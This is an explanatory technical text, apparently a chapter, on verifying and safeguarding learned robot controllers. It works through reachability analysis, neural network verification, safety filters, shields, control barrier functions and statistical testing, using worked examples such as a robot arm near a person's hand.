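Suppose the arm's gripper moves along a straight line towards a person's hand. Two numbers describe the state, the distance d between gripper and hand and the speed v at which it shrinks. The unsafe set contains every state with d ≤ 0. The arm can change v at a rate of up to 5 metres per second squared, and the person can change it at up to 1 metre per second squared by moving the hand.

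Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all the states from which avoiding contact with the arm can no longer be guaranteed. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a game in which the controller acts to keep the system out of the unsafe set and the disturbance acts to push it in. Here the disturbance is a person's movement. People don't normally try to cause contact, but assuming the worst possible movement gives a guarantee that holds for every movement within the stated limit.

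In the worst case, the arm brakes fully while the hand accelerates towards it, so the closing speed falls by only 4 metres per second squared. The smallest distance that the arm can guarantee is then

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{8} \qquad \text{for } v > 0$$

At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, an arm 12.5 centimetres away or less can't be guaranteed to avoid contact. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. From any state outside the tube, the arm can still stop in time.

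Few systems have such a simple formula. Usually a computer starts from the unsafe set and works backwards in time, using the equation

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\left(0,\; \max_a \min_b \nabla V \cdot f(x,a,b)\right) = 0$$

Here f is the rate at which the state x changes under control action a and disturbance b, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. The equation maximizes this rate over a and minimizes it over b. Because of the outer minimum, contact at any moment counts, even if the gripper later moves away. In the example, the shrinking distance lowers V at a rate of v and the braking raises it at a rate of 4 × v/4 = v, so the two cancel and the formula solves the equation.

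The computer stores V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per point, the grid takes up 40 kilobytes for two variables, 40 gigabytes for five and 4 terabytes for six. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) calls this grid a large tabular value function, which makes it closely similar to the table used in Q-learning. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) gives five variables as the practical limit.

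Some systems have structure that reduces the computation needed. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split a system into smaller parts, and a method for linear systems that computes V at a single state without a grid. Faster computers also help, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's own graphics processor. But on a grid with 100 points per variable, a computer 100 times as powerful can handle only one more variable.

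*DeepReach* (2020) replaces the grid with a neural network, which it trains to satisfy the equation at sampled states. According to *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023), this extended the approach to systems with tens of state variables. However, it gives up the guarantee. If the network puts the boundary at 11 centimetres instead of 12.5, the arm will treat a distance of 12 centimetres as safe and may hit the hand. Proving that the controller is safe therefore requires proving that the network is correct. According to the 2023 follow-up on activation functions, no existing method could accurately verify such results for high-dimensional systems.

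### Checking one decision

Reachability in this form shows what the best possible controller could do. A learned policy may do worse, so engineers also have to check the policy itself. The simplest check concerns a single decision. Marzari and colleagues define it with a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy f violates the requirement if

$$\exists\, x \in X \;\text{ such that }\; f(x) \in Y$$

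For example, suppose the hand is close and the arm should choose to stop at any speed x from 0 to 2 metres per second. A tiny network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 1.5$$

The arm keeps moving if y is positive, so Y contains all positive numbers. The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks.

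Interval bounds follow the whole range of x through the network at once. Since x lies between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The highest conceivable y is therefore 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which leaves open whether the arm might keep moving. This bound is too cautious because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single x produces both. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the range wherever the answer is unclear:

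| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows together cover the whole range, and y is not positive in any of them. This proves that the arm always chooses to stop. Halving the range of every input once produces two pieces with one input, 16,384 with 14 inputs, and about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ with the Atari program's 28,224 inputs.

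Exact solvers can split on the ReLUs instead. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving zero. Once a solver fixes which ReLUs are active, the network becomes a linear formula. In the example, h₁ is active throughout, so only h₂ needs splitting. If h₂ is inactive, y = x − 1.5, and if it is active, y = 0.5 − x. Within its part of the range, each formula reaches its maximum of −0.5 at x = 1. A network with n ReLUs can require checking 2ⁿ cases.

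### Aircraft networks and larger ones

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this kind of question is NP-complete, so no known method answers every case efficiently. Their solver, also called Reluplex, is designed to avoid most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets some ReLU equations be false, corrects them one at a time, and splits only on units that it can't settle this way.

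Reluplex verified properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the aircraft and an intruder. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases per network. Reluplex proved, among other things, that certain networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

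This was a major advance, but the ACAS Xu networks were unusually well suited to verification. They were trained to reproduce a table of scores engineers had already computed by dynamic programming, and their inputs were named physical quantities. The first DQN, by contrast, took images as input and had more than 9,000 ReLUs.

Newer verifiers use better bounds. Instead of treating h₁ and h₂ as unrelated ranges, they keep track of how each depends on x. In the example, max(0, z) is never less than z/2, so h₂ is at least (x − 1)/2. Substituting this gives

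$$y \le x - (x-1) - 1.5 = -0.5$$

This proves the property without splitting. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, combines these kinds of linear bounds with branch and bound. Marzari and colleagues found that such tools outperform exact solvers on reinforcement learning policies as the number of properties grows.

The policies in that July 2026 comparison were still small, fully connected ReLU networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and getting an aircraft to rejoin a formation (Dubin's rejoin). Part of the comparison covered the harder problem of finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, instead of only checking whether one exists. VCAS in the table below is another aircraft collision-avoidance task.

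| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

On VCAS, the probabilistic method is about 20,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but it misses nearly a tenth of the unsafe region. An engineer can therefore use it to decide where more training is needed, but not to show that no unsafe inputs remain.

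Networks with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network summarizes the past in a hidden state, and a verifier has to work out which hidden states real histories can produce. Transformers add operations that aren't piecewise linear, so the simple division into active and inactive cases no longer works. Marzari and colleagues list both as open problems.

### Following the whole loop

The arm can still hit the hand despite the proof above. At 2 metres per second it needs up to 50 centimetres to stop, and the proof covers only the decision to stop, not the earlier motion that brought the arm so close at that speed. To rule out contact, a verifier has to follow the policy and the physical system together, step by step.

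A verifier normally proves that a policy is safe by computing a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set never overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe. But each step of the calculation can add states that the system can't actually reach. Suppose a robot's gripper is up to 1 centimetre to either side of its target, and at every step the policy moves it back by half the remaining offset. The true offset after one step is at most 0.5 centimetres. A crude interval calculation treats the offset (−1 to 1) and the correction (−0.5 to 0.5) as unrelated, and so allows up to 1.5 centimetres. After ten steps, the true offset is at most 0.001 centimetres, but the calculated limit has grown to about 58 centimetres. The verifier then can't rule out a collision, although the gripper is almost exactly on target.

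Better tools track how the correction depends on the offset, and split the starting set into smaller pieces. This delays the growth of the over-approximation but requires more computation. Marzari and colleagues report that the over-approximation still grows with the horizon (the number of steps covered), and that researchers have no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps.

One response is to train policies that are easier to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) penalized the policy during training whenever the calculated set overlapped the unsafe set. They started with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthened it. When they couldn't prove a single policy safe from every starting state, they trained separate policies for different starting regions. The next table compares the longest horizon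 for which they had a complete proof with the best result from five other safe-learning methods.

| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

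The horizon is much shorter with 12 variables than with 3, although the tasks also differ in obstacles and dynamics. The mug-serving arm makes 20 decisions a second, so 15 steps would last three quarters of a second.

Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting points for each task and found no violations over 500 steps, so the policies were probably safe for much longer than the proofs cover. The extra safety reduced reward only slightly, except in lane following, where the return was 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. But the proofs assume that a known neural network describes the dynamics exactly, that there is no randomness, and that the policy observes the full state, none of which is true of the mug-serving arm.

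### Specifying safety for a camera

All these proofs require someone to write down X first. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is close and on a collision course" becomes a range for each of five numbers. "No pedestrian is hit" is just as easy to express in terms of states, since it means the distance between car and pedestrian stays above zero. But a policy that takes images needs an X made of images, and no formula specifies which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Faster solvers wouldn't help, because X has to be written down before a solver can run.

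A neural network could classify whether an image shows a pedestrian, but the proof would then cover only the pedestrians that the classifier recognises. If the classifier and the policy both miss someone in a dark coat, the car can hit that person even though the proof succeeded.

People can specify a small neighbourhood around one particular image and check whether the policy's action stays the same throughout, to rule out adversarial inputs near that image. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, tried this with 50 images from the Atari game Q\*bert. They compared an ordinary DQN with binarized networks, which are simpler to analyse because most of their weights are either +1 or −1. They gave the solver 30 minutes for each image.

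| Network | Average game score | Images verified |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,017 | 0 of 50 |
| Binarized, same layers | 498 | 39 of 50 |
| Binarized, two more layers | 2,033 | 26 of 50 |

The larger binarized network matched DQN's score, and about half of the proofs still succeeded, so training for verifiability helped. However, the proofs only showed that the action stayed the same under very small changes to the image. The changes to all the pixels together could add up to only 1% of the brightness range, which is less than three grey levels in a single pixel. A slightly dimmer lamp would change the image by many times that amount. An unchanged action can also be unsafe, since a policy that overlooks a pedestrian may still do so after a tiny change to the image.

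Verifiers are getting better at handling networks built for images. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks. But to prove something about pedestrians, engineers also have to connect images to states. Geng and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to do this. One used a neural network to generate an image from each state and verified the generator and the controller together, so the result depended on how realistic the generated images were. The other described the camera's view with an exact mathematical model, which takes considerable effort and has to be redone for every system.

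A third option is to divide the system, as the developers of Swift did, and verify only the policy, assuming that the vision system's position estimate is never wrong by more than, say, 2 centimetres. Engineers would have to support that assumption with tests.

### Small stand-ins for image controllers

Geng and colleagues looked for a way to verify an image controller without describing images at all. They trained controllers with DDPG to work from images on three simple tasks: a pendulum, a car that has to get up a hill, and a pole on a cart. Their method then works like this:

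1. Run the image controller from many starting states and record the true states along with its actions.
2. Train several small networks to reproduce those actions from the states alone. Each one covers part of the starting region.
3. Compute the states that the system can reach under each small network, using an existing verification tool.
4. Run the image controller and its stand-in from the same randomly chosen starting states, and measure how far apart they drift.
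5. Enlarge the calculated sets by that distance, and check whether they still end up inside the goal region.

For step 4 they used 60 runs in each small region and took the 58th smallest distance. A further run chosen in the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the 61 runs, so the probability that its distance is no larger than the 58th smallest of the original 60 is at least 58/61, or just over 95%.

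In simulation, between 72% and 79% of the starting regions that actually led to the goal passed the check, depending on the task. At least 97.9% of the regions that passed did lead to the goal. These results are impressive for controllers that work from images, but the check's 95% confidence level is low for a machine working next to people. Raising it to 99.999% with the same method would take at least 99,999 runs in each region. The cart-pole task had 625 regions even with only four state variables, so it would need more than 62 million runs.

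The guarantee also assumes that the runs are independent, that later starting states come from the same distribution, and that each state always produces the same image. Changing sunlight in a kitchen violates the last assumption. When the researchers added random errors to the state before generating each image, the share of the pendulum's good regions that passed fell from 79% to 67% with small errors and to 53% with larger ones.

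### Hundreds of dimensions with linear dynamics

Proofs are sometimes practical in high dimensions. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verified controllers for a system with 896 state variables in about 49 minutes on average. Verification for a system with 1,792 variables exceeded their one-hour limit.

They could do this because the systems were linear. With a linear controller, the next state is

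$$s_{t+1} = T_t\, s_t + w$$

where T_t is a table of numbers (a matrix) and w is noise within known limits. For 896 variables, T_t has about 800,000 entries, which a computer handles easily, while a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10¹⁷⁹². Multiplying such matrices gives the range of possible states after any number of steps, without a grid and without splitting.

The largest system, with 896 variables, had a much more regular structure than most systems of that size because it consisted of 32 slightly varied copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. The proof is also limited to a family of simple linear controllers that can take over from the neural network, and does not cover the network itself. It assumes known linear dynamics, bounded noise and exact knowledge of the state, and it applies to at most 1,000 steps. An arm's joints are far from linear over their full range, and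 the relation between a person's position and a camera image is even less linear.

### Repairing a policy that fails

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the policy, but this risks introducing new faults. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that changes only the decisions that cause the problem. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and take one fixed action in each, much like the pendulum's printed grid of actions. If the calculated set of reachable states overlaps the unsafe set, the algorithm looks for a different action that prevents the overlap. If no action at that step can, as with a car already going too fast to stop in time, the algorithm goes back one step at a time until it finds a change that works.

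One of Kresse and colleagues' tasks was steering a simulated car. The original controller had made no unsafe moves in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The repair changed 39 cells, took 42 seconds and removed the possible violation. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the fault was real but too rare for the tests to find, or a product of the verifier's over-approximation. In either case, the repaired controller has a safety proof that the original lacked.

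In an adaptive cruise control task, the proofs covered unlimited time. This is possible when the set of reachable states stops growing, because the verifier has then already checked every state that could come later. All five controllers passed after repair, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. But the proofs assume that the car in front never changes speed. The method also needs a measured state and reliable bounds on the dynamics. The researchers name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

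Another kind of repair deals with obstacles that appear after deployment. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x outside the unsafe set, where x′ is the next state under the policy and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If B starts at or below zero, it stays there, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. A new obstacle adds unsafe states, and the old certificate may no longer separate them from the safe ones. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalculate the certificate only near the obstacle and change the policy there if necessary. This repair succeeded in every test, on four small tasks with five new obstacles each. Where retraining from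 scratch also succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times as fast on average.

The method relies on a vision system to report the obstacle correctly, and on known limits to how quickly the dynamics, the policy and the certificate can change between neighbouring states. It checks the three conditions on a grid, so the computation required would rise steeply with more variables. It took between 50 seconds and 15 minutes to handle the first obstacle, and mostly between 11 and 85 seconds for later ones. That may be fast enough for a crate left in a warehouse aisle, but a person's hand can reach the gripper in well under a second. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) had already called it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous system, and saw more promise in monitoring the system while it runs.

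## Safeguards that check actions during operation

A monitor is more useful if it can also change what the machine does. Engineers can then prove the safety of a small component that can override the large learned policy, without having to prove the safety of the policy itself. This component, called a safety filter, checks every action the policy proposes and replaces those that could lead to the unsafe set. Cao and colleagues describe its three parts: a monitor that calculates the remaining safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over.

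The main advantage is that the proof gets no harder as the policy grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the policy (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A manufacturer could retrain the mug-serving arm's network and keep the same safety proof, even if the new network behaved differently. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the policy itself.

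### A simple controller in reserve

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about 20 years earlier. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. With a learned policy, it works like this:

1. The learned policy controls the machine in normal operation.
2. A monitor compares the current state with the region from which a simple backup controller can still recover.
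3. Near the edge of that region, the monitor disconnects the policy and the backup takes over.
4. Once the machine is safe again, the monitor may return control to the policy.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup doesn't have to do the task. For the arm, it could stop the motors. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup might fly in a circle.

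Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the architecture to a real pendulum and a small rover. They calculated the pendulum's recovery region with a Lyapunov function. They considered it too difficult to write equations covering every danger a rover might meet, so the rover's monitor enforces simpler operating limits. They also isolated the safety software from the neural network on the same computer, so that the backup can take over if the network's output is late.

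According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version returns control to the learned policy and retrains that policy on its mistakes. If the monitor returns control too early, the two controllers can alternate rapidly and wear out the motors.

### Turning a rule into a shield

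A shield enforces a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain it with a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Part of the rule is

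$$G(\text{level} < 100) \;\wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The second half therefore requires a valve to stay open for two more steps after it opens.

A program turns the rule into a shield:

1. It combines the rule with a rough model of the tank, here the ranges of inflow and outflow.
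2. It treats the result as a game in which the controller sets the valve and the environment picks any flows that the model allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
3. It finds the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In use, the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay within those states.

The tank's shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100.

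Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a DQN to drive a simulated car described by four variables. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield controlled when the submarine could surface, without lowering the score. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, a source of correct values that a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

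Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small domains with discrete states. Most shields also assume known transition dynamics. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say engineers seldom have this knowledge. Their shield accepts a range for each transition probability, which it can estimate from samples. It guarantees that the agent obeys its safety rule with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst values in those ranges.

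### Braking before a wall

A control barrier function suits continuous movement better. It is a function h of the state x, and the safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. The filter requires

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u, and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above its starting value times $e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative.

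The filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Its motors can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues use this barrier function for the problem:

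$$h(d,v) = 2d - v^2$$

The distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so ḣ = −2v(1 + u). With α = 1, the condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{2d - v^2}{2v} - 1$$

The table gives the limit for a robot moving at 1 metre per second.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 5 | 1 (the motors' limit) |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 m | 2 | 0 |
| 1 m | 1 | −0.5 |
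| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

If the policy proposes a constant speed, the filter does nothing at 1.5 metres or more. At 1 metre, it changes the proposed acceleration from 0 to −0.5. A Simplex monitor could leave the policy in control until about 0.5 metres and then brake fully, which is more abrupt.

This function works because full braking makes ḣ zero, so at least one action always satisfies the condition. Using the distance alone, h = d, would fail because a robot 10 centimetres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second would still have a positive h but could no longer stop in time.

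### Where dimension returns

The wall example needs only two variables and a short formula. For the mug-serving arm, engineers would have to find an h that covers 14 joint variables and a moving hand, and show that a permitted action exists wherever h is at least zero. Calculating h by reachability runs into the same grid-size limit as before. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safe sets found for complex systems can be much smaller than necessary, which makes the machine too cautious. A neural network can learn h instead, but Marzari and colleagues point out that engineers then have to verify that network.

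Another option is to calculate less in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a related idea in PS2-RL, which they tested on a simulated drone with ten state variables:

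1. Engineers prove that a simple controller can keep the drone within a small set of states around steady flight.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to return the drone to that set quickly and safely.
3. Before each action, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. The smallest safety margin along the simulated path serves as h.
4. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the barrier condition.

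The backup policy does not need a separate safety proof because the filter checks its simulated recovery every time. A poor backup only makes the filter more conservative. The part of the calculation that depends on the number of state variables grows with the cube of that number, so going from 10 variables to the arm's 26 would make that part about 18 times larger. The same increase would make a grid with 100 points per variable 10³² times larger.

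This is an improvement, but the simulated recovery requires a known model of the dynamics with no randomness, and nobody has one for a person's hand. Even at the wall, the filter would act too late if the real brakes were weaker than those in the model.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state. Suppose a vision system places the wall 0.3 metres too far away. The filter only keeps v² at or below 2(d + 0.3), where d is the true distance, so the robot can hit the wall at up to 0.77 metres per second. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres can restore the guarantee by subtracting that amount from every reading, although the robot may then stop as much as 0.6 metres early. No margin helps if the vision system misses the obstacle entirely.

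Adding a second vision network may not help much if both make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to the perception system itself. *CrossSafe* (2026) reviews filters that work on a network's internal description of the scene. These filters don't need a measured state, but they can't account for anything that description leaves out.

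### Safety and lost performance

Yun and colleagues measured the downsides of different safeguards. Their drone's target path was a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, but the drone had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling, so even a perfect controller had to leave the path. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 flights.

| Method | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
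|---|---|---|
| SAC with a low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Standard barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The standard filter was safe but much too cautious, because its barrier condition let it use only thrust, and not the drone's rotation, to stay below the ceiling. The high penalty worked surprisingly well. Its worst violation was 4 millimetres, and it followed the path about three times as closely as the standard filter. A designer might reasonably prefer it for a drone that only risks brushing a ceiling, but it offers no guarantee for a machine working near people.

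PS2-RL had the smallest error of all the methods, so a filter does not have to reduce performance. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, the drone remained safe but followed the path 41% to 45% less accurately. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no flight was safe.

### Removing the filter after training

Yang and colleagues wanted a policy that would stay safe without its filter. They tested their method, CBF-RL, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random environments.

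| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward (CBF-RL) | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with only the filter performed worse than an ordinary policy once the filter was removed. Cao and colleagues explain that when a fallback overrides the policy, the action taken no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the result can give the policy little feedback on how to improve its proposals. CBF-RL's safety reward provides that feedback by penalising unsafe proposals and large corrections.

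Switching off the filter raised CBF-RL's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The resulting 92.7% success rate is too close to the 91.9% for the safety reward alone to show that the filter improved the final policy. The filter helped more clearly when the robot's movements were noisy, where CBF-RL succeeded 91.7% of the time and the safety reward alone 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training.

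On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the barrier functions covered two simple distances, one from the robot to the nearest obstacle, which the software treated as a cylinder, and one from the swinging foot to the next stair. In the stair and obstacle tests without a filter, described earlier, the robot climbed steps up to 30 centimetres high.

Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to a controller that directly sets the velocity of a simplified model and satisfies the barrier condition on that model, so it doesn't guarantee this behaviour. Even for such a controller, h can fall slightly below zero between decisions, though by less as decisions become more frequent. The theorem doesn't prove that the humanoid's policy satisfies the condition once the filter is off, and it doesn't cover the robot's balance. The hardware tests show that the training can work on a real robot, but not how often it fails.

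Yang and colleagues left out the filter partly because noisy state estimates make it hard to use on a real humanoid. Removing it prevents corrections based on bad estimates, but the policy still relies on the same sensors to avoid obstacles. Later comparisons can be misleading because some kept the filter on during testing. Yun and colleagues did this with their version of CBF-RL, which they used as the standard barrier filter, and so did *BarrierFormer* (2026). The 100% safety in the drone test therefore doesn't show how safe CBF-RL is without a filter.

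### A person as the safeguard

A human supervisor can also override a policy, but may be too slow. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Around the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

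That system, Auto GCAS, is a safety filter for a human pilot instead of a learned policy. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path would come too close to the ground. It uses a stored map of the terrain, so it doesn't have to recognise the danger in a camera image.

Reaction time would matter for the arm too. At 1 metre per second, the arm can stop within 15 centimetres under a filter, moving up to 5 centimetres between checks and 10 centimetres while braking. If a supervisor takes one second to notice the danger and press a button, the arm needs 1.1 metres to stop, which is too far for a machine that puts mugs within a person's reach. To stop within 15 centimetres under human supervision, it would have to slow to about 15 centimetres per second.

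People are more useful when there is time to think. A supervisor might notice hazards that the filter's rules don't cover, such as a cracked mug or a child climbing onto the bench. People can also inspect a machine after the backup has stopped it and decide whether to restart it.

People may also switch a filter off if it interferes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore studied when pilots would pull up themselves, and set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after even one unnecessary pull-up.

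## Testing and certifying learned controllers

A safety filter can act too late, or so often that people switch it off. Both problems depend on the whole machine and the people around it, so engineers test for them by running the machine and counting failures. Often there are none, and the engineers then have to work out how strongly that result supports the claim that the machine is safe.

### What a clean record shows

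Suppose an arm fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Levine and colleagues' PR2 arm hung up the coat hanger in all 18 trials from its training positions. The bound on its failure rate is 15%, so an arm that drops about one hanger in seven could plausibly have produced the same record. The next table applies the formula to this and two other failure-free records from earlier experiments.

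| Record | Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 arm with coat hanger | 18 | 15% |
| Kresse and colleagues' car, before repair | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Wu and colleagues' policies, per task | 10 million | 0.00003% |

The second row helps explain how a verifier could find a possible violation in a controller that had passed every test. A controller can pass a thousand test runs and still have a fault that appears in three of every thousand runs.

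For large passenger aircraft, the customary target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 machines running day and night. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to 4.7 billion hours.

None of this is unique to learned controllers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) writes that two pairs of aerospace researchers (Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini) studied the problem decades ago.

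Nobody certifies an aircraft on test hours alone. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that the realistic question is how much operation adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 90% sure a system fails once in a billion hours, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in a million. After 10,000 hours without failure, Bayes' rule raises their confidence from 90% to only 90.1%, because a system of either kind would almost certainly have run that long without failing. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the limited operation before certification in commercial aviation also adds almost nothing. Nearly all the confidence has to come from design, analysis and proof, which are the kinds of evidence that large networks weaken.

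### How many miles a car would need

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applies the same formula to road vehicles. Its benchmarks are American drivers' rates in 2013, and the last column assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour without stopping.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
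| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

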